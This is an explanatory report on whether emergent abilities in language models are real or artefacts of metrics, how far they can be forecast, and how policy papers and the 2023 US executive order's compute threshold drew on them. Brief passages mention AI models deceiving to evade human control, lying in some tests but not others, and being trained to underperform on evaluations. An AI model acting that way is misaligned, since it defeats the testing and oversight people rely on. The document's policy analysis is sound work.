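GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this account quite well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If three digits have to be right and errors are independent, these scores correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of size between the first two models and 19 points per doubling between the last two, so it seems to accelerate. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so it improves a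 great deal without accelerating.

Multiple-choice tests work differently, because the answer may be a single token. A model gets full marks on a question as soon as the right option becomes the most probable one, however narrowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models this with a hidden score z = a log s + b, which rises steadily with scale s. The benchmark records only whether z is above a threshold, so the reported ability switches from 0 to 1 when z crosses it. A whole benchmark jumps only if many of its questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale, and the formula doesn't explain why they would.

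### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they marked answers right or wrong, the ability to produce correct four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under right-or-wrong scoring. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts for an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p.

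This is strong evidence about these two tasks, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed. It's less informative about the exact shape of the curve, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the second largest. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" in these plots.

In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a pattern across BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if models really changed suddenly, the jumps should appear under every sensible metric. A statistical measure of emergence flagged at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two of them: exact string match, which requires every character of an answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade. But the 92%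 is hard to interpret without a base rate. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

The LaMDA models' outputs were public, so the team could rescore them with a different metric. For multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps, they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. According to the 2025 survey, this analysis covered three tasks.

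Finally, the team created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving a model credit only if it recognised every character in a set. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but they cannot show that a metric produced any particular jump in a language model.

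*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* concludes only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and says that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the models were private, yet PaLM and Chinchilla account for at least 93 of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. A news article from Stanford's institute for AI left out both "some" and the question mark in its headline, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

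### Why a smooth metric may not be enough

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. His main point was that users often want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for it is a poor measure of whether the model can add. The same is true of many dangerous tasks. An attacker gains nothing from a program that almost breaks into a computer, so a metric chosen for its smoothness may not measure what people worry about.

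Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very useful if it allowed researchers to predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The 2022 paper had already compared loss, a smooth metric, with strict scores on six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, but the team could not tell from the loss where the scores would start to rise.

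Metrics expected to change smoothly with scale did not always do so. On a transliteration task based on the International Phonetic Alphabet, the LaMDA models' loss bent sharply at about the scale where their scores jumped. Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The p^L mechanism cannot produce that shape, because p^L rises whenever p does.

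The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with much of the Stanford argument but thought it proved less than it seemed to. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Some real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly reasoning tasks such as long arguments or calculations, where one mistake can ruin every later step. The p^L curve then describes the task's real difficulty, and changing the marking scheme would not make a model with p = 0.7 reliable at it.

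Barak also argued that researchers may not know how to split a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. The Stanford team could count wrong digits because the parts of a sum are obvious. It is much harder to identify the parts of an original mathematical proof and decide how much credit each deserves.

These replies mostly concern how to interpret scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University instead looked for thresholds that remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against loss rather than size or compute.

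Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. This rise is less dramatic than the word "jump" suggests, but a forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would still have missed it.

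Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with smoother metrics. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but this was misleading because a model that is only guessing can improve its score a lot just by becoming less confident. A model that guesses with high confidence can score as badly as 2, while one that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. None of the models did better than 0.75 before the threshold.

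A smooth Brier curve doesn't necessarily show growing ability, which weakens the Stanford team's LaMDA result. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks, and that the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at the scale where scores rose. The evidence from Du and colleagues is also limited. They tried the smoother metrics on two of the four datasets, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer. They also say there is no guarantee that larger models will have further thresholds.

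Chance can produce another kind of jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers from different random starting points, then tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. The models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. Companies train their largest models only once, so if the same happens with those models, two neighbouring points on a plot may differ partly by luck.

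The dispute was not fully resolved as of November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during training. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

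### Whether researchers can forecast the jump

If sudden jumps in scores hide smooth progress, tracking the smooth quantity should make it possible to predict when the score will rise. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tried this and got discouraging results. They examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed training compute at each step of the calculation that turns probabilities into scores.

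Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that a model gives to the right answer out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next step compares the right answer only with the other options, which reduced the share of questions above that threshold to 40%. Marking each question right or wrong reduced it further.

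Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast mainly because they depend on how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 60% evenly among the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 60% on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of every wrong option as well as the right one. The probability on wrong options varied by orders of magnitude even when the probability on the right one was the same, and the resulting errors don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

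The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. This weakens the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, since a metric can remove the appearance of a jump and still be hard to predict. The 2024 team suggested fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but did not know whether such trends would extrapolate well.

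Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had more success with a different method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. To find out whether models that still score at chance on a task show any sign of when larger ones will succeed, they fine-tuned the weak models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, when they were still weaker, and training on more examples raised that loss further.

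The team measured the loss E at which scores began to rise for different numbers of fine-tuning examples D, and fitted the curve E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when scores would rise without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In the best cases, it worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those the team had used.

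A fourfold increase in training compute takes about a year at the rate Heim and Koessler estimate, so a warning that early would be useful. But an error of 0.1 in loss can be large for frontier models. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula implies that a developer starting from Chinchilla would need about 30 times the compute to reduce loss by that much. Snell and colleagues worked with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, for which the same reduction takes a smaller increase in compute.

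The method also requires somebody to have chosen the task and collected examples of it, often at least a few hundred, so there is nothing to fine-tune on for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Larger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues knew there was a jump to find. They also tested a harder set of programming problems as a stand-in for future abilities.

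Research since then has improved forecasts mainly on tasks where models already show some ability, as in Krajewski and colleagues' tests. In 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

### A jump in the score and a jump in the model

As the ten-token example shows, a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the underlying model. Claiming that a model changed abruptly therefore requires other evidence, such as a bend in a continuous metric that guessing cannot explain, or a change in the model's internal workings. Du and colleagues have some evidence of the first kind for exam questions, but nobody has published anything comparable for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

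The argument is much weaker against the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues knew on which tasks performance had jumped before they looked for a metric that made the rise smooth. A forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand and also know how it relates to success. Suppose a forecaster knows that next year's model will get each step of a task right 99% of the time. The model will complete a ten-step task in 90% of attempts, a 100-step task in 37%, and a 1,000-step task in 0.004%. To predict whether the model will succeed, the forecaster must also know how many steps the task has, and Barak pointed out that people may learn this only after a model has completed the task.

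## Emergent abilities in government papers

Policymakers were reading about sudden jumps in AI abilities before Wei and colleagues published their paper in June 2022, and they continued to do so after the Stanford reply of April 2023. Several documents that reached them cite the reply, and one includes a fairly long response to it. But there is no evidence that the reply changed any recommendation, mainly because few recommendations depended on the jumps being sudden.

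### Two papers written for policymakers

In February 2022, a team at Anthropic published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), partly for policymakers who wanted to regulate AI. The team included Amodei and Hernandez, who had drawn the 2018 compute trend, and Kaplan and McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws. The team argued that a developer can predict a large model's loss before training it, but not which tasks it will be able to do. Predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so companies build more of them, but nobody knows beforehand what harm the models could do, because their abilities are unpredictable.

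Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abrupt gains. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second was Gopher's performance on MMLU, where versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% (guessing scores 25%) and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The third was program writing by Google models, where the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase. All three tests mark answers right or wrong, so the Stanford explanation could apply to any of them. The Gopher scores also come from models more than 45-fold apart in size, so performance could have risen gradually between them.

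The team could not discuss the reply, which appeared 14 months later, but they acknowledged how little they knew. In their experience, abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked researchers to find out how often jumps happen, on what kinds of task, and whether any "leading indicators" give warning of them. Wei and colleagues partly answered the first question by counting 67 jumps in 210 tasks.

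Their other recommendations were computing resources for academics, better evaluation tools, experiments with governance and regulation, and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These rested largely on a different kind of surprise, in which people discover abilities that a model already had. For example, AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, seemed to have a single purpose until players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

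*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to regulate the most capable models: dangerous abilities can arise without anybody predicting or detecting them, safeguards can fail, and models spread quickly. Because of the first, which the paper calls the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", rules that cover only sensitive uses, such as policing, would miss a general-purpose model that turned out to be dangerous when somebody else used it. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

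As evidence, they reprinted a chart from Wei and colleagues and wrote that specific abilities can improve "quite suddenly", in tasks as varied as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They called the phenomenon "debated", cited the Stanford reply, then three months old, and responded to it in an appendix. Like Wei, they argued that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, and they added that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will predict success.

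Their example was a wrong answer to a mathematics question, which could count as nearly right for different reasons. If the question is 12 × 3, an answer of 35 is only one away from the right answer. An answer of 15 is 21 away, but a model could reach it through a single mistake, adding instead of multiplying. The two ways of giving partial credit rank these answers in opposite orders, so they could produce different forecasts. This is a good objection to relying on smooth metrics for prediction, and the 2024 work on multiple-choice tests later supported it, but it isn't evidence that models themselves change suddenly.

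Anderljung and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on how scores rise with scale, so the Stanford reply did not affect it. Users had found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Further training on specialised data, or access to tools such as a search engine, could also add abilities after release. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

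Others who retold the argument sometimes left out the caveat about emergence. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, is part of a series with the same three divisions: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation. The article also includes the Farsi example and the odd string, but it does not mention the dispute. Readers learn only that abilities sometimes "pop up or improve sharply and unexpectedly" when developers scale models up.

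CFG concluded that governments should not rely on testing alone, and proposed liability rules, controls on hardware and internationally supervised laboratories as possible additions. Its main argument for this holds whether or not emergence is real. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, the testers know that it can lie, but a model that lies in none of them might still lie in a situation they did not test.

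### The discussion paper for Bletchley

In October 2023, the UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper for participants in the international AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The paper's section on scaling reprints a chart from Hoffmann and colleagues, with a caption stating that training error "reduces predictably with compute". Two pages later, the paper includes the emergence chart from Wei and colleagues, with a caption stating that individual capabilities "may appear suddenly or unexpectedly".

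The UK government explained that average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably, but performance on specific real-world problems is much harder to forecast. It wrote that in some documented cases models had shown no improvement up to a certain scale and then improved rapidly, "though the interpretation of these examples is contested". It added that, whatever the right interpretation, nobody could yet reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain.

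The footnotes are mostly sound. Footnote 81 cites Kaplan and Hoffmann for the scaling laws, and 83 cites two benchmark studies for the link between predicting text and performing tasks. Footnote 84 cites Wei and colleagues, and 85 cites the Stanford reply. Footnote 82, which accompanies a chart of the total compute used to train OpenAI's models, mistakenly defines FLOP per second.

"Contested" is accurate, but a minister who did not follow the footnote could not tell whether critics doubted the test results, the suddenness or the unpredictability. The government was right to fall back on unpredictability. The Stanford team had offered an explanation for apparent suddenness, but nobody had shown how to list a future model's abilities in advance.

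The government was less careful in other passages. It wrote that users and researchers often find surprising capabilities that testing before release had missed. As an example, it cited research showing that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which is a surprising inability. A page later, it correctly cited the same research as evidence of a limitation. Another footnote, in a passage about how hard it is to predict an AI system's behaviour, cites Wei and colleagues, this time without the Stanford reply.

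Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, who had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. There is no public record of who suggested what, though either might have pressed for the word "contested". The government said the paper did not represent the panel's views or government policy.

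The UK government expected rapid progress to last for several years, citing growth in compute, better algorithms, rising investment and improvements made after training, as well as the scaling laws. It was less sure about progress after 2030, because a single training run might cost $150 billion by then. That figure assumes that a $50 million cost triples every year for seven years. The correct result is about $109 billion, but that would still be a serious obstacle.

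The UK government's *Frontier AI*, whose subtitle describes it as a paper on "the need for further research into AI risk", concludes with a modest recommendation for that research and a shared international understanding of the risks. The dispute over emergence could hardly weaken this recommendation, because uncertainty about emergence is a reason for more research. The web version is marked as updated in April 2025, but its passage on emergence is unchanged from 2023.

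### What governments took from the summit

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the summit's roundtable on unpredictable advances. The roundtable's published description refers to "leaps" in ability as developers rapidly scale models up, which is close to the claim that Wei and colleagues made. Zeng's summary, which appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), states that current systems can do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and that further surprises are very likely as investment grows. It doesn't mention sudden jumps or the dispute about them.

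The roundtable also expected surprises because models can connect to other systems in more combinations than anyone can check before release. The summary calls for rigorous testing in secure conditions. It also notes that developers cannot withdraw an openly released model if it later proves dangerous. That concern depends only on the possibility that an ability might go unnoticed until after release.

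In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union made a weaker claim still. They agreed that the capabilities of advanced models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", but made no claim about sudden jumps. Incomplete understanding does not always make prediction hard, since researchers can predict loss quite well without fully understanding why the scaling laws hold. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and to pursue transparency from developers, better evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing.

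The Bletchley countries also commissioned a series of scientific reviews. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence for policymakers. According to the Australian Department of Industry's summary, it makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments have to decide for themselves what follows from any finding about emergence.

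In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the clearest account for policymakers. CSET explained the claim and the reply, and warned that the popular press had exaggerated emergence. The television programme 60 Minutes, for instance, had told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills", which is not part of any scientific definition of emergence.

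CSET then asked what a smooth metric would look like for something officials worry about, such as the biological attack plans in RAND's experiment. A smooth metric that could predict when models would start to help with such plans might exist but would be hard to devise. People also can't forecast an ability they haven't thought to measure. CSET recommended more research on prediction and measurement.

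| Document | Date | Claim about emergence | Cites the dispute | Recommendation that draws on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | February 2022 | Loss improves smoothly, but specific abilities can appear abruptly | No, it predates the reply | Study how often jumps occur and what gives warning of them |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Dangerous abilities can arise suddenly or go undetected | Yes, and answers the reply | Testing, monitoring after release, limits on large jumps in compute |
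| UK government, discussion paper | October 2023 | Sudden gains have occurred, but their interpretation is "contested" | Yes, in a footnote | More research into AI risk |
| UK government, roundtable summary | November 2023 | "Leaps" are a topic for discussion, and more surprises are very likely | No | Rigorous testing in secure conditions |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Capabilities are hard to predict | No | Evaluation, testing tools and shared research |
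| CSET | 2024 | Jumps may be smooth under other metrics, but prediction is still unreliable | Yes, at length | More research on prediction and measurement |

### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

Together, these documents argue that scaling is predictable, so progress will continue, but that it will bring surprises because abilities are unpredictable. These claims can seem contradictory. Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

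Both claims can be true because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task contributes very little to it. Suppose sums account for one token in a thousand, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.1. The probability it gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 90%, so the model goes from poor to fairly good at sums. Yet this lowers its average loss by only 0.0019. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the average by about 0.07, so the change in sums would account for less than 3% of the improvement, too little to notice on the loss curve.

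When individual tasks improve abruptly, the average across hundreds of them stays smooth only if the jumps happen at different scales. The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected do seem to be spread out. GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, whereas Word in Context needed a PaLM model with roughly a hundred times as much compute.

The weather comparison is too reassuring in two respects. Meteorologists can estimate the chance of an extreme July day because they have long records of how far July days stray from the average, but researchers have no comparable record for AI abilities. Unexpected abilities also accumulate, because developers can generally reproduce an ability once a model has it, whereas a heatwave ends.

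The two claims conflict when somebody uses the smooth curve to forecast a particular ability. Amodei came close to doing this. In February 2022, he and his co-authors wrote that specific capabilities could not be predicted ahead of time, but seventeen months later he extrapolated to a specific one in his Senate testimony. Anthropic's testers had already seen partial success in biology, which is better evidence than a falling loss, so he did not flatly contradict himself.

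The combination is also hard to refute by observation, because steady progress seems to confirm one half of the argument and a surprise seems to confirm the other. It would count against the first half if loss stopped falling as compute grew, and against the second if forecasters regularly predicted the next model's new abilities before it was trained.

CSET offers a little evidence on forecasting from competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, in which forecasters predicted scores on chosen benchmarks. In 2021 they badly underestimated the following year's results, but their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. The improvement is encouraging, but the organisers had told the forecasters which abilities to think about, so the competitions did not test whether people can foresee abilities that nobody has listed.

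### Which recommendations need a sudden jump

Most of the recommendations require only the weaker premise that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Tests before release and scrutiny by outside experts are useful whether an ability grew gradually or appeared all at once, because they assess the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a short risk assessment about every three months, which depends on users finding new ways to get more out of a model that is already on sale. They also considered a compute threshold, which requires only a rough correlation between compute and danger.

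The value of their proposal to avoid large jumps between models, by contrast, depends on how sharply abilities appear. They suggested defining a large jump as some multiple of the compute used for the biggest model already known to be safe. Such a rule could require intermediate models between sizes as far apart as GPT-3's 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, across which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%.

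If a rule had allowed only a doubling in size each time, OpenAI would have had to train three models in between. If accuracy per digit rose steadily with each doubling, as the Stanford reply suggests, those models would have got roughly 18%, 34% and 57% of the sums right, and testers would have expected the ability to emerge. If the ability instead appeared suddenly between two sizes, all three might have scored about 8%, and testers would have had no warning. The recommendation therefore works better if the Stanford reply is correct, although it comes from the paper that argued hardest against that reply.

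Anderljung and colleagues also proposed that developers run small-scale experiments before training a large model, to predict whether it will be dangerous. These experiments would be of little use if abilities appeared with no trace in smaller models, which they partly acknowledged by calling for research into better prediction. They also suggested more frequent checks during training. These checks would matter more if abilities appeared more abruptly, since an ability could appear between one check and the next.

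Emergence is a bigger problem for another idea that Anderljung and colleagues discussed, which was to exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already known to be safe. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at a dangerous task, much as a PaLM model beat larger ones on 14 of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. Anderljung and colleagues recognised that a better algorithm or dataset could give an apparently inferior model an unexpected advantage, and they left the definition of frontier AI open.

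None of these documents shows a recommendation changing because of the Stanford reply. Before the reply, Ganguli's team recommended better evaluation, red-teaming, and best practices that could grow into standards and legislation. Anderljung's team recommended much the same after it, and added the possibility of licences. The reply may still have had some influence, because officials may have dropped ideas from unpublished drafts. In the published texts, though, it affected only the wording, as in the UK government's use of "contested".

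CSET reports a stronger official reaction. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the reply had led to the 2022 paper being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The footnote in the committee's letter does not support CSET's reading. If the committee did mean that paper, "debunked" is much stronger than Schaeffer and colleagues' own conclusion that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages.

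The reply was more useful as advice on testing than as a reason to regulate more or less. A pass-or-fail test of a dangerous ability gives a model zero whether it fails at the first step or the last. Regulators could also ask developers how far each model got, for instance how many stages of a simulated cyberattack it completed. This might provide the leading indicators that Ganguli and colleagues asked for in 2022, though only for dangers that people had already thought of.

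## The compute threshold in the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This gave the government a way to pick out the models that need scrutiny, a problem the papers written for the summit had left unsettled. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold.

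### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards.

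Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, who owned the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to share the results of any red-team tests, but Biden did not order them to run such tests. He imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national security.

Most of the definition concerns what a model can do, which is hard to establish before the model exists. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to qualify, as Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported for TIME. Biden therefore told Commerce to work out technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, these interim thresholds applied:

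| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Total |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Total |
| Computing clusters in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second | Rate |

These thresholds did not match the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that could help someone build a weapon met the definition, but the interim rule did not require its developer to report it. The rule did require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even harmless ones.

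Reaching the cluster threshold would have taken about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at full rated speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. At a third of that speed, as OpenAI assumed in its 2018 estimates, they would need about five weeks. A smaller cluster could still train a reportable model by running for longer.

The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one, and less research supports it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense. Specialised biological models need about 100 times less compute than general ones, so many more organisations can build them. Data quality matters more to their abilities, and researchers have published little on how they scale. By July 2024, one model was estimated to have exceeded the threshold. A regulator would also struggle to check how much of a model's training data was biological.

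Some dangerous models need hardly any compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, which none of the order's thresholds would have covered. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents.

Elsewhere in the order, Biden made the reliance on extrapolation explicit by telling the Department of Energy to build testing tools capable of "assessing near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", so that the tests would still be current when the next models arrived.

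### Where 10²⁶ came from

The order contains no explanation of the number. According to Scharre, who attended a briefing before the order's release, an administration official said there that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but would probably cover the next generation. This account is second-hand, and the White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment, but it seems to be the best evidence available.

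The remark is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The table shows how soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023 training compute would reach the threshold at the growth rates discussed earlier.

| Growth rate | Time to grow fivefold | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 8 months | November 2023 |
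| 5x a year (Epoch AI, 2026) | 12 months | March 2024 |
| Doubling every six months (Epoch AI's figure at the time) | 14 months | May 2024 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models) | 23 months | February 2025 |

In October 2023, anyone extrapolating from the six-month doubling time would have expected a model to cross the threshold within about seven months. If the official's remark is accurate, the administration chose 10²⁶ operations because of where it fell on the compute trend, so the threshold was based on a forecast of the next models' size, without an estimate of how dangerous they would be.

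The rest of the explanation for 10²⁶ is guesswork. The drafters may have rounded up, since it is the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. They may also have borrowed the number, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ among researchers' proposals for a line above existing models. Three months before the order, Anderljung and colleagues had devoted an appendix to a legal definition of frontier AI. Some readers suspected, without offering evidence, that the leading companies had negotiated the number in private. The origin of the biological figure is even less clear, because there is no comparable remark from an official about it.

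According to Heim and Koessler, a regulator who picks 10²⁶ ought to believe that no existing model has worrying abilities, even after later improvements. The condition about later improvements is demanding, because techniques applied after the main training run, such as further training on specialised data or better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. GPT-4 was only a factor of five below the threshold, so a much-improved GPT-4 might have matched an unimproved model above it. Still, the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024 found no significant effect, which is some support for leaving out the models of 2023.

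### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to pick out the few models worth examining. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. They compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment. The European Union likewise requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform with 44 million may be no safer.

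Compute suits a regulatory threshold mainly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and so can secure the model against theft from the beginning. A cloud provider can check the figure from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. The cost of training also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which few start-ups or universities could spend on one model.

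Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger than compute, but they cannot be run until the model exists. They are also expensive and easier to game, since a company could choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler would use test results, not compute, to decide which safeguards to require. If a model turned out to be harmless, its developer could drop the precautions. They thought the order mostly followed this approach, because it required information rather than particular safeguards.

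A filter of this kind depends much less on the scaling laws than Amodei's testimony did. It requires the models trained with the most compute to be, on the whole, the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, but no one has to predict which abilities a model will have at 10²⁶ operations, or when they will appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggests setting a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, and testing every model above it.

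### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere published the most detailed criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that no government had justified its choice of number, and that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast.

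Hooker accepted that adding compute had produced persuasive gains and was the least risky way for a company to improve its models, and she expected the largest systems to keep growing for a while. She also accepted that scale increases some risks, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But those risks appear in models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the order did not cover.

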